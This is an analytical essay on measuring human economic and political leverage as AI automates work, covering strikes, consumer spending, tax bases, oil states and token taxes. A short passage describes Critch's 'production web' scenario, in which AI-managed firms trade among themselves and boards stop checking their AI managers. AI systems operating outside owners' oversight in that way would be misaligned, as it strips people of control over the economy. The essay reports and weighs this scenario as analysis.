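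The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone used the term "positional power" for the leverage workers have because production depends on them. In *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983), he estimated it from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A modeler can trace these purchases between industries to estimate how much production depends on a given group of workers. Moody reports, in a New Politics review of *Labor Power and Strategy*, that position had some effect on wages but little on how readily workers went on strike. One possible reason is that the threat of a strike was enough. If so, the number of strikes is a bad measure of leverage, because the strongest groups may seldom need to strike.

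Later research gives some support to a link with pay, but it doesn't isolate position very well:

- Samartzidis and colleagues studied 248 regions in 24 European countries from 2000 to 2010. Regions that made more specialized inputs had higher labor shares, even after accounting for differences in union membership and unemployment. The result explains differences between places better than changes over time. Specialized inputs may also require scarce skills, which raise wages without any threat of a strike.
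- Bloesch, Larsen and Taska looked at individual workers. They used Danish records to measure how much a firm's profits fell when a worker died, along with American job postings to see how different the positions within a firm were. Occupations in which one person's absence was more costly had higher wages.
- Nowak, in *Strikes and decent work*, disputes Perrone's view that workers gain most from power they hold in reserve, and reports that strikes bring a wage premium of 13 percent.

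Wallace, Rubin and Griffin (1989), in *The positional power of American labor, 1963–1977*, applied the approach to the United States. More recently, *Structural Leverage at Work* proposed combining American input-output tables with data on who works where to measure positional power by occupation instead of industry. Measuring by occupation would suit a model of automation better, because AI may replace an industry's clerks long before its electricians.

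Direct evidence also shows that strikes stop work elsewhere. IZA, a research network in labor economics, describes a study of British engineering firms in 1960–70. In the later years, strikes by hundreds of thousands of workers left nearly as many others idle.

Positional power can't be added up across groups. If truck drivers and power workers could each stop all production, adding the losses from each group's withdrawal would give 200 percent of output. A modeler should instead calculate the loss when both groups stop work together, which is 100 percent.

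A large withdrawal loss can also provoke a response from the state. Moody's review cites Katy Fox-Hodess, who has studied dockworkers in Latin America and argues that governments are more likely to intervene in more strategic industries. In 2002, for example, George W. Bush used a federal labor law to halt dockworkers' actions on the American west coast. The withdrawal loss measures how much output depends on a group, not whether its members can organize a withdrawal.

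### How the loss depends on time

Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, show how much the duration of a disruption matters. If computer chip production, a market of about 500 billion dollars, becomes 5 percent less efficient, the long-run loss is about 5 percent of what buyers spend on chips, or 25 billion dollars. In the short run, a 5 percent shortage of chips can stop 5 percent of the production of everything that contains them. These goods are worth about 5 trillion dollars, so the short-run loss can be 250 billion dollars, ten times the long-run loss.

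The short-run loss depends on the value of all the products that need the missing input, while the long-run loss depends on the cost of the input. Elliott and Jackson quote the economist Larry Summers on electricity, which is only about 4 percent of the economy. A standard calculation would imply that losing 80 percent of electricity would reduce output by about 3 percent, though there would hardly be an economy left.

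These findings conflict with the specialization measure used by Samartzidis and colleagues, which treats an input that many industries use as easier to replace because no one has tailored it to a particular customer. For Elliott and Jackson, wide use makes a sudden shortage worse. Power workers could therefore rank low on specialization but very high on the disruption a shortage would cause. Elliott and Jackson's measure is the better guide to a strike of a few weeks, because finding another supplier or building new capacity can take months or years.

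A port shows how the loss changes over time. Suppose it supplies factories that produce 40 million dollars of goods a day and hold five days of parts. After 30 days, the factories can bring their parts through another port at an extra cost of 2 million dollars a day. Ignoring any production they make up later, a dockworkers' strike costs:

| Length of strike | Total loss | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|
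| 5 days | 0 | 0 |
| 15 days | $400 million | $27 million |
| 60 days | $1,060 million | $18 million |

A withdrawal loss means little without a duration. The modeler can express it as a fraction of output, or multiply that fraction by daily output to get currency per day. In an economy that produces 10 billion dollars a day, a loss of 0.3 is 3 billion dollars a day. For a single employer, the GMB union estimated that an eight-day strike at Amazon's warehouse in Coventry, England, would cost the company 2 million pounds, or 250,000 pounds a day. The figure also appears in Moody's review, but it comes from the union that was organizing the strike.

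Lowering the elasticity in the production function only partly captures the short run. Elliott and Jackson point out that such a model still assumes that prices adjust and that the remaining inputs go where they are most useful. In a sudden disruption, workers and machines stand idle because one part is missing. A modeler who cares about strikes could use two values for the withdrawal loss, one for the first weeks and one for the period after employers have found replacements. In Restrepo's economy, the second value would approach zero long before the first, because moving compute to jobs that people have just left also takes time.

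Leverage also depends on how much the people who stop work lose by stopping. Elliott and Jackson measure one country's power over another as the damage it can cause per unit of damage to itself. The same ratio works for labor and includes the costs that Harsanyi wanted to count. If the dockworkers lose 1 million dollars in wages for each day that they stop 40 million dollars of production, the ratio is 40. It falls to 2 once the factories use the other port. *Why Some Strikes Last Longer* (2026) relates a strike's length to each side's capacity to absorb its costs, and an institution that can keep partly running absorbs some of the disruption. Automation could therefore weaken a strike well before it can replace every striker.

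### Trained people, remaining tasks and installed machines

The withdrawal loss fails the freeze test, so the modeler has to calculate it from stocks and from assumptions about how people and machines work together. Three stocks matter most.

The first stock is trained people, counted by occupation. The second is the number of tasks not yet automated. AI developers reduce this stock, and new kinds of work add to it. A count of tasks can mislead, because if machines do 99 of 100 tasks but nothing works without the last, the economy still depends completely on the people who do it. The third is installed machines, including computers. This stock grows with investment and shrinks as machines wear out. A modeler can count the machines or measure their capacity, for example in operations per second.

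These stocks can change slowly while the withdrawal loss drops suddenly. If machines become able to do the last essential task, the long-run loss from a complete withdrawal can fall from 100 percent to the labor share as soon as firms have installed enough of these machines, even though there are almost as many trained people as before.

Skills disappear more slowly. Bloesch and colleagues describe skills that people acquire on the job and can't transfer to other positions or firms. When automation removes such jobs, it also removes the places where new workers would have learned them. Suppose 100,000 people maintain a country's power grid. Each year 3,000 retire and 3,000 learn the work on the job. Machines then take over half the jobs, and training falls by half. In the next year 3,000 people retire, 1,500 learn the work, and a tenth of the 50,000 without jobs lose the skill. The stock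 of trained people falls by 6,500.

This drain can raise or lower leverage. While the grid still needs people, it makes strikers harder to replace because fewer outsiders can do the work. Once machines can run the grid alone, the company loses little from a walkout, however many trained people exist. Their number matters again if the machines fail, or if the public wants to take the grid back from them. With 90,000 trained people, the country could return to human operation within weeks, but with 5,000 it might first need years to train more.

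## Consumer spending

A company that has automated all its work still has to sell what it makes. If most of its buyers are people, they keep some hold over the company even after it stops employing any. As a measure of leverage, this gives a share:

consumption share = final spending that people direct ÷ all final spending

Final spending is spending by whoever ends up using a product. A family's new car counts, and so does a factory's new robot, but the steel in the car doesn't count separately because the price of the car already includes it. The final buyers are households, governments, foreigners, and firms that invest. The unit of spending is currency per year, and the share is a fraction from 0 to 1.

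### What the official figure includes

Kulveit and colleagues give a consumption share of about 70 percent for the United States, citing the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (2024). This share overstates the spending that people direct, because official household consumption includes medical care that insurers and government programs pay for, and the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that algorithms already recommend products to consumers. If an AI assistant chose all of a family's groceries, the family would only partly direct that spending, even though the money was theirs.

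The consumption share also doesn't show who is spending. Suppose the richest 10 of 100 households spend as much as the other 90 combined. If the 90 cut their spending by a third and the 10 raise theirs by a third, the share stays the same. A modeler should track income groups separately. For the United States, the Consumer Expenditure Survey breaks down household spending by income.

### The wealth behind the spending

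Consumer spending is a flow, so it fails the freeze test, and the consumption share is an auxiliary variable. The stock behind spending is household wealth, meaning savings, homes and shares minus debts. This stock grows when people spend less than their income and shrinks when they spend more. A modeler can count claims on future income, such as pension rights, as a second stock.

Wealth divided by yearly spending gives the number of years people could keep spending at the same rate if their income stopped. A family that spends 45,000 dollars a year could last four months on 15,000 dollars in savings, or 22 years on a million dollars in shares if the shares kept their value. People who lose their wages may keep spending from savings for a while, so the consumption share can stay high while their stock of wealth shrinks.

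### Why firms might automate away their own customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why the loss of consumer spending may not stop an individual firm from automating. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the saving but shares the loss of that worker's spending with its rivals. This may undermine the common argument that automation must limit itself because firms need customers and customers need wages.

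In their model, several identical firms sell the same product and decide what fraction of their tasks to automate. Two quantities matter for each automated task:

saving = wage − cost of AI

lost sales = wage × fraction of income workers spend on the product × fraction of lost wages that nothing replaces

In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the product, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 percent of lost wages. Replacing a worker who earns 100 dollars saves 70 dollars and reduces sales by 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 dollars. If seven firms share that loss equally, each loses 5 dollars, so the firm that replaces the worker gains 65 dollars, while the seven firms together gain 35.

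Suppose the cost of fitting AI to a task rises steadily from zero for the easiest task to 100 dollars for the hardest. Each firm automates until the cost of automating one more task equals its own gain from doing so, which happens at 65 percent of tasks. Firms would earn the most as a group if they all stopped at 35 percent. Averaged over all of a firm's tasks, automation adds about 6.10 dollars of profit per task at 35 percent, but only 1.60 dollars at 65 percent. Workers also lose income from automation, so both firms and workers would be better off with less of it.

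Foresight doesn't help firms, because in this model a firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. In a harsher case, AI saves only 20 dollars per task and costs nothing to install. Every firm then automates every task and ends up 15 dollars worse off per task. A monopolist would automate nothing, because it would bear the full 35 dollars of lost sales per task.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on each automated task would correct the problem. In the example, the tax would be 30 dollars, equal to the sales that rivals lose when a firm automates a task. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not change the incentive to automate, because it raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates.

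Firms as a group can depend on people's spending even when no single firm has enough reason to protect it. In a model of leverage, the consumption share measures the group's dependence. Workers can't use that dependence to bargain with their own employer unless someone, such as a government that taxes automation, acts for firms as a group.

The model covers one sector and one period, and the paper doesn't test it against data. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, but say layoffs have not yet reached the scale this would require. They warn in their introduction that firms could automate their way to "boundless productivity and zero demand", but sales never reach zero in their equations because some demand comes from outside the sector and automation doesn't reduce it. How much firms need workers as customers depends on the size of that outside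 demand, which the model takes as given.

### Who else could buy

Owners could replace some of the lost spending. The basic model assumes that they spend nothing on the product, but an extension lets them spend part of their profits on it. In the first example, if owners spent half of their profits on the product, firms would automate about 61 percent of tasks instead of 65, still far above the 35 percent that would maximize their combined profits. In the harsher case, every firm would automate every task unless owners spent at least seven-eighths of their profits on the product.

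*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) reaches a similar result for a local economy. Owners' spending changes the size of the feedback, but the feedback remains if workers spend at least as large a share of their income locally as owners do. It can disappear if displaced workers quickly find other local jobs. Jobs in another region don't have this effect, because the workers' spending moves there too.

Firms could also sell to the state and to one another. In an extreme version, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls the "production web", companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities automate almost completely and trade mostly among themselves. Their automated factories can build nearly anything, so they eventually need no input from companies outside the web. They keep expanding, and less and less of what they make benefits people.

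National accounting allows firms to sell everything they make even when households buy little of it. In an economy with 100 units of final spending, household spending could fall from 70 to 10 while government spending rises from 15 to 30 and investment from 15 to 60. Data centers, power stations and robots count as final goods when a firm installs them for its own use, so firms don't always need human customers.

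It is less clear that anyone would want such an economy. Investors normally build a factory because they expect to sell what it makes, and those sales usually depend, directly or indirectly, on consumer spending. But owners may want to accumulate wealth instead of spending it, and a state may want weapons. Either motive could keep investment going for a long time.

Critics of the production web scenario argue that if a company's AI managers do what its shareholders want, the company can grow as fast as its rivals and still pay out profits when the shareholders want to spend them. Critch answers that boards would stop checking their AI managers' decisions because the checks slow the company down, and no board could let its company be the only slow one. If he is right, the danger comes from owners losing control of their companies, which a model of consumer demand alone would not capture.

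### A simulation in which demand never runs short

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models 2,000 households along with firms, a government and the rest of the world. The model is stock-flow consistent, meaning that every payment one party makes is received by another, and every financial asset is someone else's liability. Automation follows a preset schedule, with machines eventually doing about 95 percent of tasks.

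Households spend 85 percent of their income from work, 35 percent of their income from capital, and a small fraction of the value of their shares. Ignoring that last part, taxes and foreign owners, a modeler can calculate what automation does to consumption:

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Income from work | 60 | 10 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 60 + 30 = 90 |
| Spending out of work income | 51 | 8.5 |
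| Spending out of capital income | 14 | 31.5 |
| Total consumption | 65 | 40 |

Income from work falls by 83 percent but consumption by only 38 percent, because owners spend part of what workers used to earn. Almost four-fifths of the remaining consumption comes from owning capital. A household without capital could lose most of its spending even if the consumption share still looked substantial.

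Lost consumer spending can't cause a recession in this simulation because Wossnig assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can and that firms invest whatever nobody consumes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume nearly the opposite, that workers' lost spending disappears unless other income replaces it. Neither model can show whether firms need human customers, because each assumes an answer. To test this, a modeler would have to let firms decide how much to invest based partly on expected sales.

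The main findings concern a country that uses AI owned abroad. The foreign owner collects about 13 percent of the country's output in fees and uses the money to buy shares in the country's companies. Without a tax on these fees, the owner ends up with about 70 percent of the capital stock. A 10 percent levy on AI revenue reduces its share to about 50 percent. A 30 percent tax on the fees as they leave the country, with the proceeds going to residents, reduces it to 40 percent.

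The 70 percent figure is an extreme case, because the foreign owner can spend its fees only on the country's assets. If it took all its fees as goods instead, it would end up owning none of the capital, though the country's output would be about 30 percent lower. Wossnig also assumes the size of the fees, and notes that the leading AI companies still lose money. If the fees grew with automation, the foreign owner could acquire nearly everything.

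### Spending that someone else pays for

The consumption share has a more basic weakness, which is that it ignores where people's money comes from. Three households might each spend 45,000 dollars a year:

| Source of income | Who could stop it | What stopping it would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | The employer | The household's work |
| Dividends | The company's board | A dispute with shareholders, who can replace the board |
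| Transfers | The government | Votes, if elections still matter |

A transfer is money the state pays to households without requiring work in return. Suppose wages fall from 60 units to 10, and the state taxes firms 50 units and pays them to households. If households spend all their income, they still spend 60, so the consumption share does not change. But firms now pay 50 units in tax and must hand over 50 units of goods to get that money back as sales. Without the tax and the transfer, they could keep the goods or build something else, so they don't need the spending that the transfer funds.

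Transfers may still raise profits in a recession, when idle factories can make extra goods cheaply. They also benefit a firm that sells a lot to households but pays little tax. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a basic income raises every firm's profits, but the model doesn't subtract the cost of funding it.

Transfers generally make households depend on whoever pays them. If the payer stops, households can't retaliate by withholding the spending that the transfers funded, because they have already lost that money. A modeler should therefore record spending from transfers separately. Otherwise, a simulation could show people keeping all their leverage as consumers until the government cancels the payments.

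### Living on capital

Capital could give people an income that doesn't depend on work or on yearly budget decisions. It is also a stock, because it is part of household wealth.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that owners' share of the economy can shrink during fast growth even if their wealth rises, because newer or faster-growing fortunes may rise much more.

Households that spend more of their returns than the average owner lose their share of total capital, but this can happen very slowly. Suppose all capital earns 20 percent a year and the average owner reinvests 99 percent of the return. The economy's capital then grows 10,000-fold in about 51 years. Over that time, a household that reinvests only 95 percent keeps about 71 percent of its original share, and its capital grows about 7,100-fold.

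The reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that people can live on a small part of their returns. If the household spent 35 percent of its returns, as in Wossnig's simulation, its share would fall to about 5 percent of its original level, even though its wealth grew 500-fold. Someone with 10,000 dollars in shares would earn 2,000 dollars in the first year and would probably have to spend all of it.

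The second assumption is that everyone earns the same return. If the household's assets earned 10 percent instead of 20, it would keep little more than 1 percent of its original share even if it spent nothing. A fund that owns part of every company would protect people from this, unless the fastest-growing companies stayed private. In Wossnig's simulation, differences in returns are the main cause of inequality. When the typical spread in returns between households rises from 3 to 7 percentage points, the richest 1 percent's share of wealth rises from 12 to 39 percent. So Millidge's argument is much stronger for people with small or old-fashioned holdings than for those who own part of every company.

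People who save also provide money that firms may need for investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when automation can pay for its own expansion without savings from wages, a point it calls "breakaway". Before breakaway, workers could in principle slow automation by saving less. Afterward, the income from machines and AI is enough to finance more of them, so saving less would no longer slow automation.

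Once a company has its shareholders' money, it doesn't need them the way it needs workers. Shareholders have a say because company law lets them elect the board and courts enforce their claims. Ownership is therefore closer to a vote than to labor, and a modeler should make it depend on whether the state keeps protecting property.

### Choosing products and withholding money

Consumers influence the economy mainly by choosing one product over another. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes relying on these choices even when AI runs all production. The economy would serve people by making what their purchases show they want. The paper draws on the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who showed that a certain kind of central planning is essentially equivalent to a market of profit-seeking firms. But consumers' influence is proportional to how much they can spend, so people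 with no money have none. Choosing between two brands of bread also gives people no say over how much grain goes to bread and how much to fuel for machines.

People have much less power to withhold money than to spend it, because they can't stop buying food or heating for long. In a boycott, they usually stop buying from one company and spend the money elsewhere. This can hurt the company while total consumption stays the same, so the consumption share is a poor measure of how well boycotts work.

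The share of a company's revenue that comes from households matters more. Suppose a company has sales of 100 million dollars and a profit of 10 million, and loses 40 cents of profit for each dollar of lost sales. Suppose also that a tenth of households stop buying from it. If households account for 60 percent of its sales, it loses 6 million dollars in sales and 24 percent of its profit. If they account for only 10 percent, it loses 4 percent of its profit.

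Even a boycott that badly hurts a company may not change government policy. In 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up most of the city's bus passengers, began a 381-day boycott against segregated seating. The bus company lost much of its income, but the city kept bus segregation in place until the federal courts struck it down.

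## The tax base

The Montgomery boycott took fares away from a bus company, but the city government didn't live on bus fares. Governments live mainly on taxes, and most taxes today come from what people earn and spend. This suggests another measure of leverage:

tax-base share = revenue from people's own work and from spending they pay for themselves ÷ all public revenue

The numerator leaves out taxes on profits, dividends and machines, because a state could still collect these if nobody worked. The denominator includes non-tax income, such as the profits of a state oil company. In an oil-exporting country, a figure based on taxes alone could leave out most of the government's income.

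### Where tax revenue comes from now

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them rich. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*, social security contributions made up 25.5 percent of the average member's tax revenue in 2023, the latest year with final figures for all members. Personal income tax made up 23.7 percent, taxes on consumption 31.3 percent, corporate income tax 11.9 percent and property taxes 5.1 percent.

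Personal income tax falls on several kinds of income. In a special chapter, the OECD (2025) divides it by source for 29 countries. On average it raised 8.6 percent of GDP, of which 6.0 came from employees' pay, 0.9 from self-employment, 1.2 from pensions and benefits, and 0.5 from capital. Applying these proportions to the average member gives a rough breakdown:

| Source | Share of tax revenue |
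|---|---|
| Work: social contributions, and income tax on pay and self-employment | 44.5% |
| Consumption | 31.3% |
| Capital income: corporate tax, and income tax on dividends, interest and rent | 13.3% |
| Property | 5.1% |
| Income tax on pensions and benefits | 3.3% |
| Other | 2.5% |

The breakdown is approximate because the 29 countries don't perfectly represent all 38, and some of them can't separate the sources cleanly. The tax-base share is about 45 percent if no consumption tax counts and 76 percent if all of it does. The right figure is in between, since some consumers live on dividends or benefits.

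These figures don't yet show states moving away from taxing workers. The share of personal income tax that came from employees' pay fell in 19 of the 29 countries between 2011 and 2023, but tax on that pay rose as a share of GDP in 18. The OECD (2025) reports that social contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 countries in 2024, according to preliminary figures.

### Why a state might bargain with taxpayers

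In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi assumed that rulers raise as much money as they can. Collecting taxes by force is expensive. A tax office has to chase five people if 95 of 100 taxpayers pay without being chased, but 40 if only 60 do. Levi used the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" for people paying because they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that their neighbors are paying too, though they also know that the government punishes those who don't. Because this compliance depends partly on trust in the government, rulers who want to raise revenue cheaply have a reason to keep their promises.

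This applies less well to modern employees. In many countries the employer deducts income tax before paying wages, so workers can't refuse to pay it without the employer's help unless they stop working.

Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien asked which taxpayers get the most from such bargains. In *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985), they tried to explain why European monarchs who wanted to tax trade and other movable wealth had to consult its owners. In their model, the government wants revenue, and taxpayers can move or hide what it taxes. The more easily a group can do this, the closer policy comes to what that group wants.

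Suppose landowners pay 80 units of tax and merchants pay 20, and the two groups want opposite policies. If the ruler sides against the merchants, they move 40 percent of their business abroad. If the ruler sides against the landowners, they can hide only 5 percent of their harvest.

revenue at risk = what a group pays × fraction it would withdraw

The merchants put 20 × 0.4 = 8 units at risk and the landowners 80 × 0.05 = 4. The merchants have twice the leverage although they pay a quarter as much. Leverage in this model depends on both the size of a tax base and its responsiveness, which economists call elasticity.

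This is a serious problem for the tax-base share, which measures only size. Wage earners resemble the landowners, since most of them can't easily emigrate or hide their pay. The owners of AI systems resemble the merchants if they can move computing or profits abroad. When revenue shifts from wages to AI, the state has less reason to bargain with workers and more reason to bargain with those owners, who may get more influence per dollar of tax than the workers had. A modeler who uses this definition should therefore also estimate an elasticity for each group.

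### The evidence from oil states

A rentier state gets much of its revenue from payments such as oil income rather than from taxing its people. If the need for taxpayers makes governments responsive, rentier states should be less democratic. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He measured reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by GDP. In 1995 this ratio was 46 percent in Kuwait, 34 percent in Saudi Arabia and 13 percent in Norway.

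Ross found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, even outside the Middle East and after accounting for other likely causes. Exports of other minerals had a similar association. But his measure doesn't record how governments funded themselves, and low taxes are only one possible explanation. He also considered that oil money pays for patronage and security forces, and that growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually accompany democracy. He cites John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that rulers account for how they spent the money. In Waterbury's view, heavy taxation had produced revolts there but no pressure for democracy.

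Ross compared different countries, but oil and dictatorship could go together across countries without one causing the other. For example, weak institutions might keep a country both from becoming a democracy and from developing any industry besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore used long historical series to follow each country over time. One of their measures was the percentage of government revenue that came from oil, gas and minerals, which is close to the reverse of the tax-base share. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and many of their estimates pointed toward more democracy.

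Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2012), a draft of an article published in 2014, that the long series mix two periods. Foreign companies kept much of the income from oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry and took the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder democracy from about that time. Later work estimated missing data instead of dropping the countries and years that lacked them. It undermined the 2001 result but also found an effect after the nationalizations.

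The version limited to recent decades seems the most plausible, since oil should free a government from its taxpayers only if the government receives the income. But its defenders narrowed the claim after critics challenged the original, which is a reason for some caution. A modeler could make the effect of revenue on government responsiveness a parameter, run the simulation with it at zero and at several positive values, and apply it only to AI income that the state collects. The oil evidence would provide little support for a result that appears only at a high value.

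That evidence is also more informative about dictatorships that stay in place than about democracies that lose their hold over the state. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Most of the countries that people worry about in connection with AI are already democracies too, so the effect there could be much weaker.

### Automation and European budgets

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates what automation would do to public budgets in the European Union if tax rates stayed the same. Its model has a private sector and a public sector that provides services such as health care and education. Machines can do some of the tasks in each sector, and a sector's labor share equals the fraction of its tasks that people still do. By this measure, machines do about 54 percent of private tasks and 22 percent of public ones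 in the 2023 data.

European governments collect about 37 percent of labor income in tax but less than 20 percent of capital income. When 100 euros of income move from workers to the owners of machines, the state loses a little over 17 euros. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 percentage points of private tasks and 2.5 points of public ones. About 82 percent of the economy is private, so the labor share falls by roughly

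0.82 × 5 + 0.18 × 2.5 = 4.5 percentage points

Multiplying by the difference in tax rates gives a loss of 0.79 percent of value added, the value of everything the economy produces before consumption taxes.

The effect on the budget then depends on public services. If they grow with demand and so keep up with the economy, the deficit rises by 0.87 percent of value added even though output grows by 12 percent. If the government keeps them at their old level, the deficit falls by 1.54 percent, because services become a smaller part of a larger economy.

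The model's tax rates and income shares imply that, of every 100 euros of value added, the state at first collects about 19.2 euros in taxes on labor, 9.4 in taxes on capital and 16.0 in taxes on consumption. After automation, value added rises to about 112.6 euros and the three taxes yield 19.7, 11.6 and 18.0 euros. Taxes on labor yield slightly more because wages rise by 2.8 percent, but their share of the total falls from 43 to 40 percent.

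Bastani and colleagues describe their scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that everyone who wants a job has one, so the model leaves out the lost taxes and extra benefits that unemployment would cause. They also assume that capital is available at a fixed price. If the amount of capital were fixed instead, wages would fall by 9 to 10 percent, but the deficit would rise by less. If governments raised pensions and other cash benefits only in line with prices or wages, spending on them would shrink enough relative to the economy to more than offset the rise in the deficit.

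Ownership matters more than most of these assumptions. If foreign investors own all the added capital, and each country taxes only its own residents' capital income, the deficit rises by 2.9 percent of value added whether or not services grow with demand. If countries instead tax capital where firms use it, the increase is 0.8 percent when services grow with demand and 0.2 percent when they don't. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, so the foreign-ownership case is plausible for Europe.

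People lose leverage when the government replaces their taxes with money from another source. A larger deficit isn't the same thing, because a government short of money may need its taxpayers more, and by Levi's reasoning should treat them better.

### Taxing the use of AI

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a percentage surcharge on sales of tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies count when they bill customers. Cloud companies that run AI models would check the number of tokens, use a standard rate for each type of model if they couldn't, and demand access to the model's inner workings as a last resort. Irwin, Wu and Barez acknowledge that reliable ways to do the first two don't yet exist, and that firms running AI on their own machines could escape the tax.

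The case for new taxes rests partly on a limit to what labor can yield. Irwin and colleagues take this formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood:

highest possible labor tax revenue ÷ GDP = labor share ÷ (1 + elasticity × labor share)

The elasticity here measures how strongly taxable labor shrinks when the tax rises. If it is 0.5 and labor receives 60 percent of income, the state can collect at most 46 percent of GDP from labor. If labor receives 10 percent, the maximum is 9.5 percent. OECD countries collected 34.1 percent of GDP in all taxes in 2024, so a tax on labor alone could not pay for a state of today's size if labor received only 10 percent of income.

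A token tax would be due where the customer is, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centers. In Bates and Lien's terms, this makes the tax base less mobile and should reduce AI companies' influence over the governments that tax them. Powerful governments may still defend the companies. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and the proposal suggests that groups of countries act together.

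It also presents token taxes as a remedy for gradual disempowerment, but this argument is weaker. Irwin and colleagues, like Kulveit, compare a state living on AI revenue to an oil state, and they conclude that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. But a large tax on AI would itself give the state an income that doesn't depend on people's work. Suppose a state raises 40 billion dollars a year, 30 billion of it from people. Automation halves that 30 billion, and a tax on firms' use of AI replaces the missing 15 billion. The budget is as large as before, but the tax-base share has fallen from 75 percent to 37.5 percent. Under another definition of leverage, the same tax could look like a gain.

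The proposal would tax only final consumption, so it exempts firms' use of AI. An insurer that replaced its claims department with AI would not pay the tax, but a family that paid for an AI tutor would. This exemption fits poorly with the aim of removing machines' tax advantage over workers, an aim that Irwin and colleagues share with supporters of robot taxes. Taxing only consumption also means that the revenue would count as coming from people, as long as they earned the money they spent on AI.

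The comparison with rentier states also needs correcting. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but they cite nothing that directly supports this. The claim doesn't fit Saudi Arabia, which Ross would count among the high-income states whose failure to become democratic has puzzled scholars. The better-off Gulf states are closer to relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say in decisions.

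### Gross and net contributions

The share calculated so far includes the tax people pay but not the benefits they receive. A household that pays 30 units of tax a year and receives 10 in benefits provides the state with 20 units to spend on other things, which the state would lose if the household left. Another household that pays 15 and receives 40 also pays tax, but the state would save 25 units a year if that household left.

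Suppose a country consists of 100 households like the one that pays 30, and the state spends 2,000 units on everything besides benefits. Households pay 3,000, which covers that spending and 1,000 in benefits. Automation then cuts each household's payment to 15 and raises its benefits to 40. Households now pay 1,500 and receive 4,000, so the state needs 4,500 from other sources, such as taxes on machines. Their net contribution has fallen from 2,000 units to −2,500, meaning that the state now supports them. Their gross share of revenue has fallen only from 100 percent to 25 percent (1,500 of 6,000 units), which makes their leverage look reduced but still respectable.

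Consumption tax revenue can include money that the state paid out. If the state pays a family 120 dollars and the family spends it on goods that cost 100 dollars plus 20 in tax, the treasury records 20 dollars of revenue, but that money came from the state. If the state stopped the payment, it would lose 20 dollars of revenue and save 120. Income tax on state benefits works the same way. According to the OECD, income tax on pensions and benefits raises 6.3 percent of GDP in Denmark, but this includes tax on occupational pensions, which aren't all state money.

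A gross measure should therefore exclude tax that people pay out of transfers. A net measure can include it if the modeler also subtracts the whole transfer. In the example, the family's net contribution is 20 − 120 = −100 dollars, so the family costs the state 100 dollars. Excluding the 20 dollars and then subtracting 120 would count the tax twice.

The modeler must also decide which government spending counts as something people receive. In the European model, taxes on labor and consumption come to about 35 percent of value added. Subtracting cash benefits, which are 17.6 percent, leaves a surplus of a little under 18 percent. Subtracting public services as well, which are another 18.3 percent, leaves about nothing. Europeans would then appear to have no fiscal leverage, even today. This seems wrong, because a government that closed its schools and hospitals would soon have fewer taxpayers.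 It is simpler to subtract only cash transfers and treat public services as a separate quantity.

People with a negative net contribution can also have a strong claim on the state. Pensioners usually receive more than they pay, but they may have contributed for 40 years and can vote. The tax base measures only the money the state would lose if people stopped paying, so the model has to represent legal claims and votes elsewhere.

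### Unit and status

A modeler can express the tax base in currency per year or as a share of public revenue. The choice matters because, in the European scenario, taxes on labor rise in euros while their share of revenue falls. The amount in euros is better for judging whether a state could survive a tax strike, and the share for comparing its dependence on people with its dependence on machines. Net contributions should stay in currency, since a negative share of revenue is hard to interpret.

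The quantity fails the freeze test in either form, because taxes are a flow and the tax-base share is a ratio of two flows. Both can change as soon as a parliament changes a tax rate. The underlying stocks include the number of people in work and the wealth they own. For the state, the important stock is its financial reserves. A government that spends 100 billion dollars a year and has 300 billion in a fund could go three years without taxes, while one that has no savings and can't borrow would have to negotiate within weeks.

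## Votes and formal decision rights

Pensioners who receive more from the state than they pay, and people who lose their jobs, can still vote against the government, because the right to vote doesn't depend on being useful. The number of voters is a stock, measured in people, because it could easily be counted from the electoral register even if the economy were frozen at one moment. Its inflows are people who reach voting age or become citizens, and its outflows are people who die, emigrate or lose the right to vote.

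None of those flows depends on automation. If machines took over every job tomorrow, the register would still contain 50 million names. A model that measures human leverage by the number of votes will show no loss until somebody changes election law.

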